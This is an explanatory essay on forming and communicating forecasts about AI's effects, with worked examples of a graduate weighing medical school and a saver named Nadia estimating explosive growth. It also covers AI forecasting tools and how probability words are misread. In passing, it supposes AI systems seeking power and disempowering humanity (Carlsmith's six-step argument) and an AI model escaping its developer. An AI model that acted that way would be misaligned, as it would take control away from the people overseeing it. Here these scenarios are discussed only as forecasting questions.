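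New information can also widen a range. Suppose someone paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell heads from tails. They then take a statement you know nothing about and write it on one side and its opposite on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. They toss the coin, and the statement lands face up. Before you looked, your credence in heads was exactly 50%. Now you know that the coin landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it's false. Since you have no idea which, your credence in heads could be anything from 0% to 100%. The same would have happened if the opposite had landed face up.

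Philosophers call this *dilation*, and some see it as a reason to reject imprecise credences. But Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that something similar happens in a much wider class of theories. Learning how little you know about a related question can reasonably make you less sure.

You can spend a little money or effort now to have more choices later, instead of simply waiting. The AI company employees who asked the US government to build the capacity to pace AI research wanted something like this, since the government could later decide whether to use that capacity. But keeping options open takes resources, and a government that prepares for every possibility may not prepare well for any of them.

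You can also reduce the harm from a disaster without knowing how likely it is. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, called this approach "fail safer" on the panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School. Disaster managers have succeeded if a disaster that would have killed 100,000 people kills 4,000 instead. Spare hospital capacity would be useful in a plague whether or not AI helped to cause it. This approach is no use against extinction, because nobody would be left to recover.

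### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If a loss is large enough, expected value can justify almost any precaution against it. If the precaution that costs 1 would prevent a loss of 50 trillion instead of 50, it would be worth buying at any risk above 1 in 50 trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the philosopher Blaise Pascal's argument that you should believe in God however unlikely God's existence seems, because the reward for believing would be infinite. They worry that people who include everyone who might ever live in the loss will conclude that preventing extinction must always come first.

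Ignoring any probability below some limit, such as one in a million, gives different answers depending on how you group the risks. A one-in-a-million risk that you take every day for 30 years adds up to about 1.1%, so you would ignore it if you counted by the day but not if you counted by the decade. A better test is whether there is any evidence that the action helps more than it harms. If someone says that banning AI has a 1 in 50 trillion chance of saving civilisation, you can reply that it might just as easily prevent a discovery that would have saved it. Without evidence favouring either possibility, the two cancel out.

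None of this applies to a risk of 1%, which is not tiny. A 1% chance that AI would kill everyone alive today amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, not counting future people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications for policy, but they object that nobody has good evidence for the 1%. People often confuse this objection with Pascal's problem.

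### Choosing a career

Weirich's *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* describes a college graduate deciding whether to go to medical school. She can't give exact numbers for her chances of succeeding or how much she would enjoy being a doctor. She now also has to consider whether hospitals will still need new doctors when she finishes. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% to 50% chance that AI will have taken over the work by then. Her alternative is a job she could start now.

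She may have always wanted to be a doctor. Medical school might then leave her 10 units better off than the job if hospitals still need her, and 5 units worse off if AI takes over the work. As long as the chance of that is below 67%, medical school is the better choice. Her whole range is below 67%, so she can choose medical school without reading more AI forecasts.

If she only slightly prefers medicine, and would gain 3 units instead of 10, the threshold falls to 37.5%. The table shows how much better or worse off she would be on average than if she took the job.

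| | If the chance is 10% | If the chance is 50% | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical school | +2.2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Job now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

She should take the job if she wants the best worst case, but go to medical school if she wants the least regret. If she has little money and a large debt would ruin her, the worst case should probably matter more to her. If her family could support her through a bad few years, regret is a better guide.

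Long plans can be worth starting even if transformative AI might arrive before they have much effect. Ord considered this when deciding whether to write another book, which would take about five years to have much effect. He gave transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving first, so the book would keep about 80% of its expected value. An option that was much better than the alternatives before you considered AI will often still be the best.

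The graduate could also take a one-year course first, if it counted towards both medicine and other jobs. Suppose the delay loses her 0.2 units, and she thinks the two ends of her range are equally likely to be right. If she learned during the year which one was right, she would go to medical school if it was 10% and take the job if it was 50%. Before subtracting the loss from the delay, she would gain 1.1 units on average, compared with 0.6 if she chose medical school now. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if she has more than a 40% chance of learning the answer that year. That seems optimistic, since experts have argued about the question for much longer than a year.

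She also can't list everything AI might do to her career. Hospitals might need just as many doctors, but AI might change the work so much that she no longer enjoys it. Savings would help her with many such problems, including ones she hasn't thought of.

Finally, she should consider her decisions together, as with Elga's two bets. Suppose she turns down medical school because AI may arrive soon, and then saves nothing because it may arrive late. Each decision might seem reasonable by itself, but she would have no medical career if AI arrived late and no savings if it arrived soon.

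## How can a person form a view of their own?

People have to work out a range such as 10% to 50% for themselves, because no expert will have answered exactly the question they face. Suppose Nadia, who is 30, is thinking of stopping her pension payments because AI might make everyone rich before she retires. She can reach an estimate in a few evenings if she does things in the right order.

### Fix the question and write down a first guess

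Nobody could say for certain whether AI had "made everyone rich", so Nadia needs a question with a definition and a date. She asks whether world output, after inflation, will grow by at least 15% in any year from 2027 to 2060, not counting recovery from a slump. At that rate, output doubles in five years. She notes that this isn't quite what she wanted to know, since the economy could boom while she stayed poor.

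The superforecaster Dan Mayland also begins with a question's wording. The Forecasting Research Institute asked him what share of American ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. He first checked whether the official definition of a driverless car might change before then. He also noticed that the starting figure covered only one company, Waymo, and wondered whether its competitors would publish their numbers.

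Nadia then writes down her independent impression, before she looks at anyone else's forecast. She guesses 20%, with a range of 5% to 50%. She adds her reasons: AI is improving very fast, but the world economy has never grown at anything like 15% a year. If she read the experts first, she could no longer tell what she would have thought without them.

### Try several reference classes

A reference class is the set of past cases from which you take a starting probability. World output hasn't grown by 15% in any of the past 150 years. Laplace's rule, which Toby Ord applied to pivotal events, also works for longer periods. If something hasn't happened in *n* years, the chance that it happens at least once in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). For the 34 years from 2027 to 2060, that is:

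34 / (150 + 34 + 1) ≈ 18%

But Nadia could also count back 10,000 years, since as far as anyone can tell there was no such year in that time. The same rule then gives 0.3%. Or she could use David Roodman's model, which treats history as one long acceleration and gives a 50% chance of growth twice that fast by 2043.

Mayland had the same difficulty with the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved one in the 25 years since the prizes began, but the problems had been around for about 100 years on average, which suggests a much slower rate. Both rates describe mathematicians working mostly without AI, and a base rate is a poor guide when the thing that might cause a change is missing from the past cases. AI then proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved the Navier–Stokes problem between September and November 2026, although the Clay Institute has not yet awarded a prize for either.

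Base rates still matter when something looks new. Electricity and the internet looked new too, and American growth stayed close to 2% a year through both. Nadia can't find a reference class that is clearly right, so she treats 0.3% and 50% as outer limits and leaves her guess at 20%.

### Split the question into steps

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to do this for AI risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened. Two years later, a group of superforecasters did the same.

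| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
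| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.2% |

The table shows that the superforecasters were *more* worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument, including the difficulty of making AI safe. But they didn't expect the failures to grow beyond human control.

Carlsmith called his 5% "highly-unstable". He got about 1% with low estimates at every step and about 40% with high ones. His central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

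Nadia splits her own question into four steps, and gives each a low, middle and high estimate.

| Step, assuming the ones above it | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI can do nearly all desk work as well as people and more cheaply | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| By 2055, robots can do most physical work cheaply | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Firms and governments let machines do most of the work | 40% | 60% | 80% |
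| Output grows by 15% in some year by 2060 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| All four | 2% | 13% | 40% |

The range is so wide partly because it runs from the result if she was too optimistic about every step to the result if she was too pessimistic about all of them. If her mistakes were unrelated, some would cancel out. But they are probably related, because someone who underestimates AI at desk work is likely to underestimate robots too.

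### How multiplying can mislead

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks nobody should forecast this way, by multiplying together the probabilities of a series of stages. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages Trump had to get through and given each a 50% chance. Once Trump was through four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than expected, and therefore more likely to survive the other two.

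It's hard to estimate in advance how likely each step would be if the earlier ones had happened, because you have to imagine being surprised several times and changing your mind each time. People are also reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 95%, so you can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps. If each step has a 50% chance, multiplying three of them gives 12.5%, and multiplying six gives 1.6%. There may also be ways to reach the outcome without all the steps.

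Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, made this objection to Carlsmith directly. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he put the risk at 77% using a three-step version of the argument and 69% using the six-step version. His estimate was lower with more steps even though he was watching for this effect.

Soares also applied the method to survival instead of catastrophe, as a participant in the adversarial collaboration later did. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 more years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take safety seriously. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Eli Lifland had a similar complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thought it mattered that Carlsmith had asked how the world might avoid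 a catastrophe rather than how it might reach a state in which catastrophe was very unlikely.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do need many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. The skill is in choosing steps that match how the world works and making any hidden common cause a separate step. In Trump's case, that step would have been whether he was an unusually good campaigner.

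Jeff Kaufman, whose estimates Yudkowsky had criticised, wanted to see how the method had performed in more cases before anyone called it a fallacy. That seems fair, since one famous failure doesn't show that people would do better without it.

The opposite danger is judging a scenario more likely because it is more detailed. "An AI model escapes from its developer by 2035, after a Chinese rival's success pushes the developer into skipping safety tests" can feel more believable than "an AI model escapes from its developer by 2035", because it explains how the escape happens. But it can't be more probable, since every escape of that kind is also an escape. Carlsmith had this doubt about his own argument. It seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future usually turn out wrong.

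You can also exaggerate a risk by listing many routes to it, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Ten separate routes at 5% each give about a 40% chance that at least one happens. If the true chance of each is 1%, the total is under 10%, yet hardly anyone would object to an estimate of 5% for any single route.

### Ask the same question in other words

The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument estimated its overall probability directly, as well as the probability of each step. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reports that their direct estimate was 1%, five times the product of their estimates for the individual steps. Part of the gap may be arithmetic, because each figure is a median and the medians can come from different people. You would also expect such a gap if the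 forecasters hadn't fully assumed that the earlier steps were true when they estimated the later ones.

Reversing the question doesn't always remove bias. Carlsmith also estimated the chance that humanity avoids this catastrophe, and got 95%. But he used the same six steps, reframed as ways to avoid the catastrophe, any one of which could prevent it, so any bias in the steps remained. It's better to estimate the chance of the whole outcome directly, without the steps.

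A few days later, Nadia estimates a 75% chance that growth will stay below 15% in every year through 2060. That implies a 25% chance of at least one year with growth of 15% or more, almost twice the 13% she got from her steps.

When she looks for the reason, she realizes she had pictured today's voters and companies facing today's clumsy robots. But her third step assumes that machines can already do nearly all work cheaply. A country that refused to use such machines would fall far behind its rivals, so she raises that step from 60% to 70%. She also raises the last step from 50% to 60%, because few jobs would be left that only people could do. She moves both ends of the range for each of these two steps up by ten points as well. Her steps together now give 18%, with a range of 4% to 52%. She keeps the old figures next to the new ones, since it would be easy to go on adjusting until she got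 an answer she liked.

### Look for cruxes and the best opposing case

Nadia's estimate depends heavily on robots. If she knew that AI would master desk work and robots would master physical work, she would raise it from 18% to 42%. But she won't know that for decades, so she needs a crux that will have an answer sooner.

She chooses to forecast whether, by the end of 2032, anyone will sell a robot that costs less than a car and can do most of the housework in a home it has never seen. She gives this a 30% chance. If it happens, she will raise her robot step from 60% to 85%. If it doesn't, she has to lower the step to about 49%, so that the two estimates, weighted by their chances, still average 60%. Her overall estimate would become 25% in the first case and 14% in the second.

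Next she writes out the best case against her view, in words that someone who believed it would accept. An economist might argue that output can't double in five years unless power stations, mines and houses also multiply quickly, and that these need land, permits and time however clever the machines are. Someone who expected explosive growth would reply that robots can build more robots, and that a single country willing to grant permits could set off a race.

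Mayland uses a *pre-mortem* for the same purpose. He imagines that his forecast has failed and asks why. If driverless cars spread faster than he expected, it might be because regulators were lenient and Tesla suddenly made its existing cars driverless. If they spread more slowly, it might be because a bad accident caused a backlash. When Nadia does a pre-mortem, she finds mostly delays that she had already counted in her last step, so she stays at 18%.

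### Adjust for what other people think

Nadia looks at forecasts only after making her own estimate. One side of the adversarial collaboration gave a 2% chance of 15% growth by 2070, and the other gave 43%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 11%. Her question's deadline is ten years earlier, and most economists expect far less growth. She lowers her estimate from 18% to 12%. She also averages the low end of her range with the 2% and the high end with the 43%, which gives a new range of about 3% to 48%.

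Someone who knew the subject well might reasonably move less. Carlsmith shifted only a little towards the superforecasters, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He also thought their 40% for the last step was largely an ethical judgement, and he saw less reason to defer to them on ethics. But he accepted that their lower number had to reduce his confidence somewhat if a higher one would have raised it.

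### Does it help to ask an AI?

Nadia could also pay for an AI forecast. AI forecasting systems are usually ordinary language models with extra software that makes them search for evidence and combine several attempts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best of them had probably matched superforecasters by July 2026. ForecastBench tests the systems on questions drawn from prediction markets and from data such as share prices.

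The human side of that comparison is old. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* complains that the AI systems keep improving while the humans they are compared with stay frozen. (The company sells human forecasts.)

Forecasters on this test also see the current market price for each market question, so they can do fairly well by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did worse than the price they had seen, and that none clearly beat it. The benchmark's own simple models scored 68 with the price and 52 without it, on a scale where answering 50% to every question scores 50. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, were one of only two entries that came close to beating them.

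Live contests also suggest that the best people and the best AI systems are about equal. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, in Astral Codex Ten, reports that humans came first and second in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, and an AI came third. Alexander also asked an AI system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It gave 7%, took five minutes and cost $8. Another company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

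When two AI systems agree, though, you learn less than you would from two people. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested three models from different companies on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters the figure is usually 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging *n* forecasts whose errors have a correlation of *r* removes as much random error as averaging this many independent ones:

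n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three AI models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. Spiro used old models, such as GPT-4o, but newer models have a similar problem. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best way to combine five forecasts from a set of recent models. The best combination used four different models. Grok 4 was only third best by itself, but leaving it out hurt the combination most because its forecasts were less like the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable.

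An AI forecast can still add information that other people's forecasts lack. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was slightly less accurate than the prices on busy prediction markets. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI, was more accurate than either alone. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites a preregistered study in which people forecast more accurately with an AI assistant, even one instructed to be overconfident.

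All of this evidence comes from questions that already have answers, and most of them asked about events only weeks or months ahead. We have very little evidence of how well AI systems forecast decades ahead. When Alexander asked about an American-Chinese treaty to slow down AI, two systems put the probability at 1% and 2.2%. He had hoped for a much higher probability, and decided that the systems aren't good at this kind of question. He may be right, but he admits that he rejected the first answer that seriously challenged him.

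If an AI system gives Nadia an estimate of 8%, she shouldn't count it as a new expert, since it has probably drawn on the same economists and essays she has already considered. Asking it for evidence she has missed, ambiguities in her question and a better opposing case would be more useful.

### Write down what would change your estimate, and stop

Nadia's last step is to write down what she expects to see. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith says he had long expected language models to improve quickly, yet still felt a jolt when he used the latest ones. If you already expected something, seeing it happen shouldn't change your view much, and a written record makes it easier to tell whether you did expect it.

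You can sometimes predict which way your estimate will move. Nadia thinks it 70% likely that AI will be able to do nearly all desk work by 2050. If it can, her 12% will rise to about 17%, and if it can't, it will fall to almost nothing. So she will probably become more confident, and there is nothing wrong with that, because the likely small rise balances the less likely large fall:

70% × 17% + 30% × 0% ≈ 12%

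The first hour of careful thought seems to help far more than the fiftieth. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median answer to one question fell by more than half when they spent an hour on it instead of ten minutes. The median sceptic's view hardly changed after 80 hours of work, but the sceptics had already debated the subject for months, so a beginner would probably learn more from the same reading. A few evenings are enough for most people. After that, more study is worthwhile if it could change a decision and if it changes your estimate by more than shifts in your mood do.

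Nadia would stop paying into her pension only if she were at least 80% sure that growth would make it unnecessary. The top of her range is 48%, so she keeps paying, and she doesn't need to know whether the true figure is nearer 5% or 30%. She can reasonably say "I don't know, but somewhere between 3% and 48%". With that range, she can neither dismiss such growth as impossible nor count on it. An investor who would change plans at 10% has more reason to keep reading, but only if more reading could settle whether the probability is above or below 10%. Otherwise the investor would do better to wait and see what robots are like in 2032.

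## How should a person say what they think?

Nadia now has an estimate of 12% and a range of 3% to 48%. Suppose a friend asks what she found, and she answers, "AI could well make us all rich." The friend can't tell what would count as rich, when it might happen or how likely Nadia thinks it is. A listener needs six things, and Nadia has already worked out all of them.

| What the listener needs | What Nadia can say |
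|---|---|
| The event | World output grows by at least 15% in one year, after inflation and not counting recovery from a slump |
| The date | By the end of 2060 |
| The conditions | None, because the estimate already includes the chance that governments restrict AI |
| The probability | About 12%, though anything from 3% to 48% seems reasonable |
| The main reasons | AI is improving fast, but cheap robots may be far off and the world economy has never grown like this |
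| Whose view it is | Her own estimate was 18%, and she lowered it after reading other people's forecasts |

Over dinner she could shorten this to "I think there's about a one in eight chance of an enormous boom by 2060. I'd have gone a bit higher, but people who know more than I do are doubtful." The second sentence helps her friend avoid counting those people's doubts twice.

People can easily drop a forecast's conditions when they repeat it. The LEAP panel's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe assumes rapid AI progress, so "experts say 10%" would misreport it.

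### Probability words

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official later asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he said about 65%, and that this startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the sentence with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

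Kent proposed giving such phrases fixed meanings, such as about 93% for "almost certain", 75% for "probable" and 30% for "probably not". He wanted to keep "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to strengthen it with a word like "serious". Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought this gave language a bogus precision. He granted them one point, that many readers are poets too and will miss a carefully defined meaning.

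The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 responses, that asked people what probabilities the panel's sentences conveyed. In every sample, people who had the panel's table of definitions still read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel meant. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University. People who saw the number in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", did much better, and for the most extreme terms the share of correct readings doubled.

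Words for small probabilities can mislead even more. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a review of research on medicine leaflets, cites a study of 120 patients taking statins. On average, they estimated the chance of a side effect at 18% when the leaflet called it "rare", but at 2.1% when the leaflet gave the number. If someone calls an AI catastrophe "a remote risk" and means 2%, a listener may likewise assume a much higher probability.

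The stakes can also change what people mean by a word. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when it described avalanches, and one took it to mean 8%. Even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche may seem high to them. Similarly, people who call human extinction "likely" may mean that the risk is too high to accept.

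Asking an AI model to interpret words like "possible" won't help much. People use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), and *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that it was the word language models interpreted least consistently.

*Verbal probabilities* explains that many organisations still prefer words because they worry that numbers look falsely precise. A rounded number with a range, such as "about 12%, but it could be anywhere from 3% to 48%", mostly avoids this problem.

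### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Nadia might fear that such a wide range will make her sound ignorant. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested how people react when a source admits uncertainty. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000). Instead of the range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

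The table combines the results of this experiment and three similar ones. It shows the effect on trust in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| What people saw besides the figure | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| A statement that the figure was uncertain | −0.55 | −0.21 |

So a range reduced trust very little, and less than a vague admission of uncertainty did. The researchers also ran an experiment on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% had no significant effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

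Later studies mostly agree. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) showed 10,519 people in 12 countries a figure for how often older people with COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and had no significant effect on trust in the source. In a second study, 2,309 British people read either an estimate of current daily deaths or a forecast for the following week. The forecast was 591, with a range of 371 to 1,081. Ranges did not significantly reduce trust in either case. But Kerr and colleagues cite another study in which a range around a forecast of COVID-19 deaths did lower people's trust in scientists.

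*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect of communicating uncertainty on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies found no effect. But people can react in opposite ways even when the average effect is near zero. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which giving a range made the source seem honest and competent to between 25% and 49% of people, and dishonest or incompetent to between 8% and 20%.

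None of these experiments tested a forecast like Nadia's. The top of her range is 16 times the bottom, and she is forecasting 34 years ahead, while the COVID-19 forecast was for one week ahead and the top of its range was only three times the bottom. Still, the evidence suggests that she will lose less trust by saying "somewhere between 3% and 48%" than by saying "it's all very uncertain", and the range is also more useful to her friend.

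### One number for doom

People who discuss AI risk often quote their *p(doom)*, a single probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The term reached a much wider public in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported growing interest in p(doom) after Anthropic's warning.

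Hubinger gave an event and a date, which many people don't do, but Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restated the claim as a chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030", about six years before Hubinger's date. "More than 10%" also has no upper limit, so it could mean 11% or 90%. Hubinger didn't say whether the figure would change if governments slowed AI down.

Often even the event being predicted is unclear. One survey asked 44 people who work on AI risk how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. One respondent wasn't sure whether this included a wonderful future that could have been much better still. Their answer would have been higher if it did and lower if it didn't, so they gave 20% as a compromise.

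Harford (2026) mocks stating a P(doom) as making up a number because the real question is too complicated (*The problem with P(doom)*). Shendruk objects that a figure like 10% sounds scientific and gives authority to a wild claim that no data support. The complaint about authority is fair even if such numbers are meaningful, because an audience may mistake a researcher's guess for a measurement.

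The best argument for stating a p(doom) is that numbers can reveal disagreements hidden by vague words. Two people who both call AI "a serious risk" may discover that one means 2% and the other 50%, and can then ask each other why.

Probabilities also help people judge whether something is worth doing, though the useful number is often the change in the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, reasons in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. This is right if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, whether the risk falls from 50% to 49.9% or from 1% to 0.9%. If it meant a thousandth of a 10% risk, the figure would be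 only about 800,000.

### False balance and exaggeration

If a television programme invites one guest who is nearly certain that AI will kill everyone and another who thinks the idea is absurd, viewers could easily conclude that experts are split evenly between those positions. Neither guest would represent the typical AI researcher, who put the risk at about 5% in 2023, but leaving out worried people would also mislead viewers. The presenter could prevent most of the confusion by saying how common each guest's view is.

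Staging a conflict between experts may also damage trust. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice looked at 48 experiments and found that most of the harmful effects of communicating uncertainty came from experiments that showed scientists disagreeing. Experts do disagree about AI, so hiding the disagreement would be dishonest. Presenting a spread of opinion is more accurate than presenting two opposing camps.

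Some people exaggerate because they think the truth won't move anyone. Suppose a campaigner believes the risk is 10% but says 50%. If listeners learn that campaigners inflate their numbers fivefold, they will divide by five and hear the next honest 10% as 2%. Reassuring people too much has the same problem. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) reports that some experts think scientists and officials too often overstated their confidence during the pandemic and lost public trust when the evidence changed. The campaigner would do better to explain why a 10% risk is already alarming.

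### When an honest number sounds odd

People can also feel pressure to adjust their estimates to fit in. In an online discussion of the survey of 44 people, one forecaster recalled feeling uneasy about an earlier survey on similar questions, because they were giving 65% to things that many respected colleagues would probably put at 10%. They worried about making the whole community look weird. They gave their true numbers anyway, perhaps partly because they believed the survey was anonymous.

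The forecaster found conversation harder. When talking to two people who might be put off by high numbers, the forecaster unintentionally gave unusually low probabilities that AI would transform the world within ten years, and noticed this afterward.

It isn't clear how much this distorts published estimates. If fear of seeming odd kept public numbers down, anonymous surveys should produce higher ones. The survey of 44 did, but three earlier anonymous surveys had produced much lower answers. The pressure can also push numbers up. The organiser of the survey of 44 was known to be very worried about AI, so some respondents may have felt that a low number would look odd.

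Writing your number down first, as Nadia did, helps here too. If your number is unusual, you can say, "I think it's 65%, but most people I respect would probably say 10%." Your listener can then decide how much weight to give your number.

### Should people who are unsure speak at all?

There is a reasonable case that people with little confidence in their views do more good by listening than by speaking. Someone who has read two essays and repeats a number from one of them adds no information, but makes the number look better supported. Public attention is also limited, and O’Donovan and colleagues think policymakers and researchers should work on the harms people already worry about instead of speculating about future ones.

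If everyone who was unsure kept quiet, the public would hear only from people who were sure. Suppose 10 people in a group of 100 think AI has a 90% chance of causing extinction, 10 put it at practically zero, and the other 80 are unsure but would say about 10%. The average of the whole group is 17%. If only the 20 confident people speak, the public hears an average of 45% and never hears the most common estimate.

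The silent people may also be the best informed. O'Donovan and colleagues cite research in the sociology of technology suggesting that those closest to a technology are usually less certain about it than those one step removed. The researchers also complain that "a few powerful voices" dominate the public debate about AI. Karanam, who worked on the same survey, makes a similar complaint in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* about prominent people who throw around "probabilities of doom".

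People therefore have strong reason not to repeat borrowed numbers, but much less reason to keep quiet about being uncertain. Gowers writes that he isn't an expert and joined the advisory panel because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. This is useful to hear from a famous mathematician because it shows that a careful person can take the question seriously without having an answer. People who have no estimate can also say so instead of inventing a number, or they can use "possible" in Kent's sense, for something important whose odds they can't judge.

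### Changing your mind in public

How someone first states a view affects how people take a later correction. In an experiment by Dries, McDowell and colleagues (*When evidence changes*), 800 people read that a fictional health authority had found no link between a new COVID-19 vaccine and inflammation of the heart muscle. They then learned that new data did show a link. The authority lost less trust when it had admitted uncertainty in its first message. A forecaster who says "about 12%, but cheap robots would raise it" similarly prepares listeners for a change in the forecast.

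When a forecaster changes an estimate, people need to know the old number, the new one, and whether the forecaster saw new evidence, found a mistake or started answering a different question. For example, someone's p(doom) might rise from 5% to 15% because it now includes disempowerment as well as extinction, even though they have seen no new evidence that AI is dangerous.

The organiser of the survey of 44 people set a good example. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see a greater than 10% chance that unsolved technical problems would permanently ruin much of the future's value. In his survey, only 11 of the 19 respondents who came closest to that description (58%) saw a chance that high. He published this comparison alongside the results and admitted he should have been less confident when he repeated the prediction.

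Nadia may have to revise her estimate at the end of 2032. If cheap household robots are on sale by then, she plans to raise her own estimate from 18% to 25%. That multiplies the odds by about 1.5, so the same evidence would raise the 12% she told her friend to about 17%. She could say, "I used to say 12%. Now I say 17%, because the robots I was waiting for have arrived." If she had only said that AI could well make everyone rich, she would have nothing to correct, and her friend wouldn't learn that she had changed her mind.
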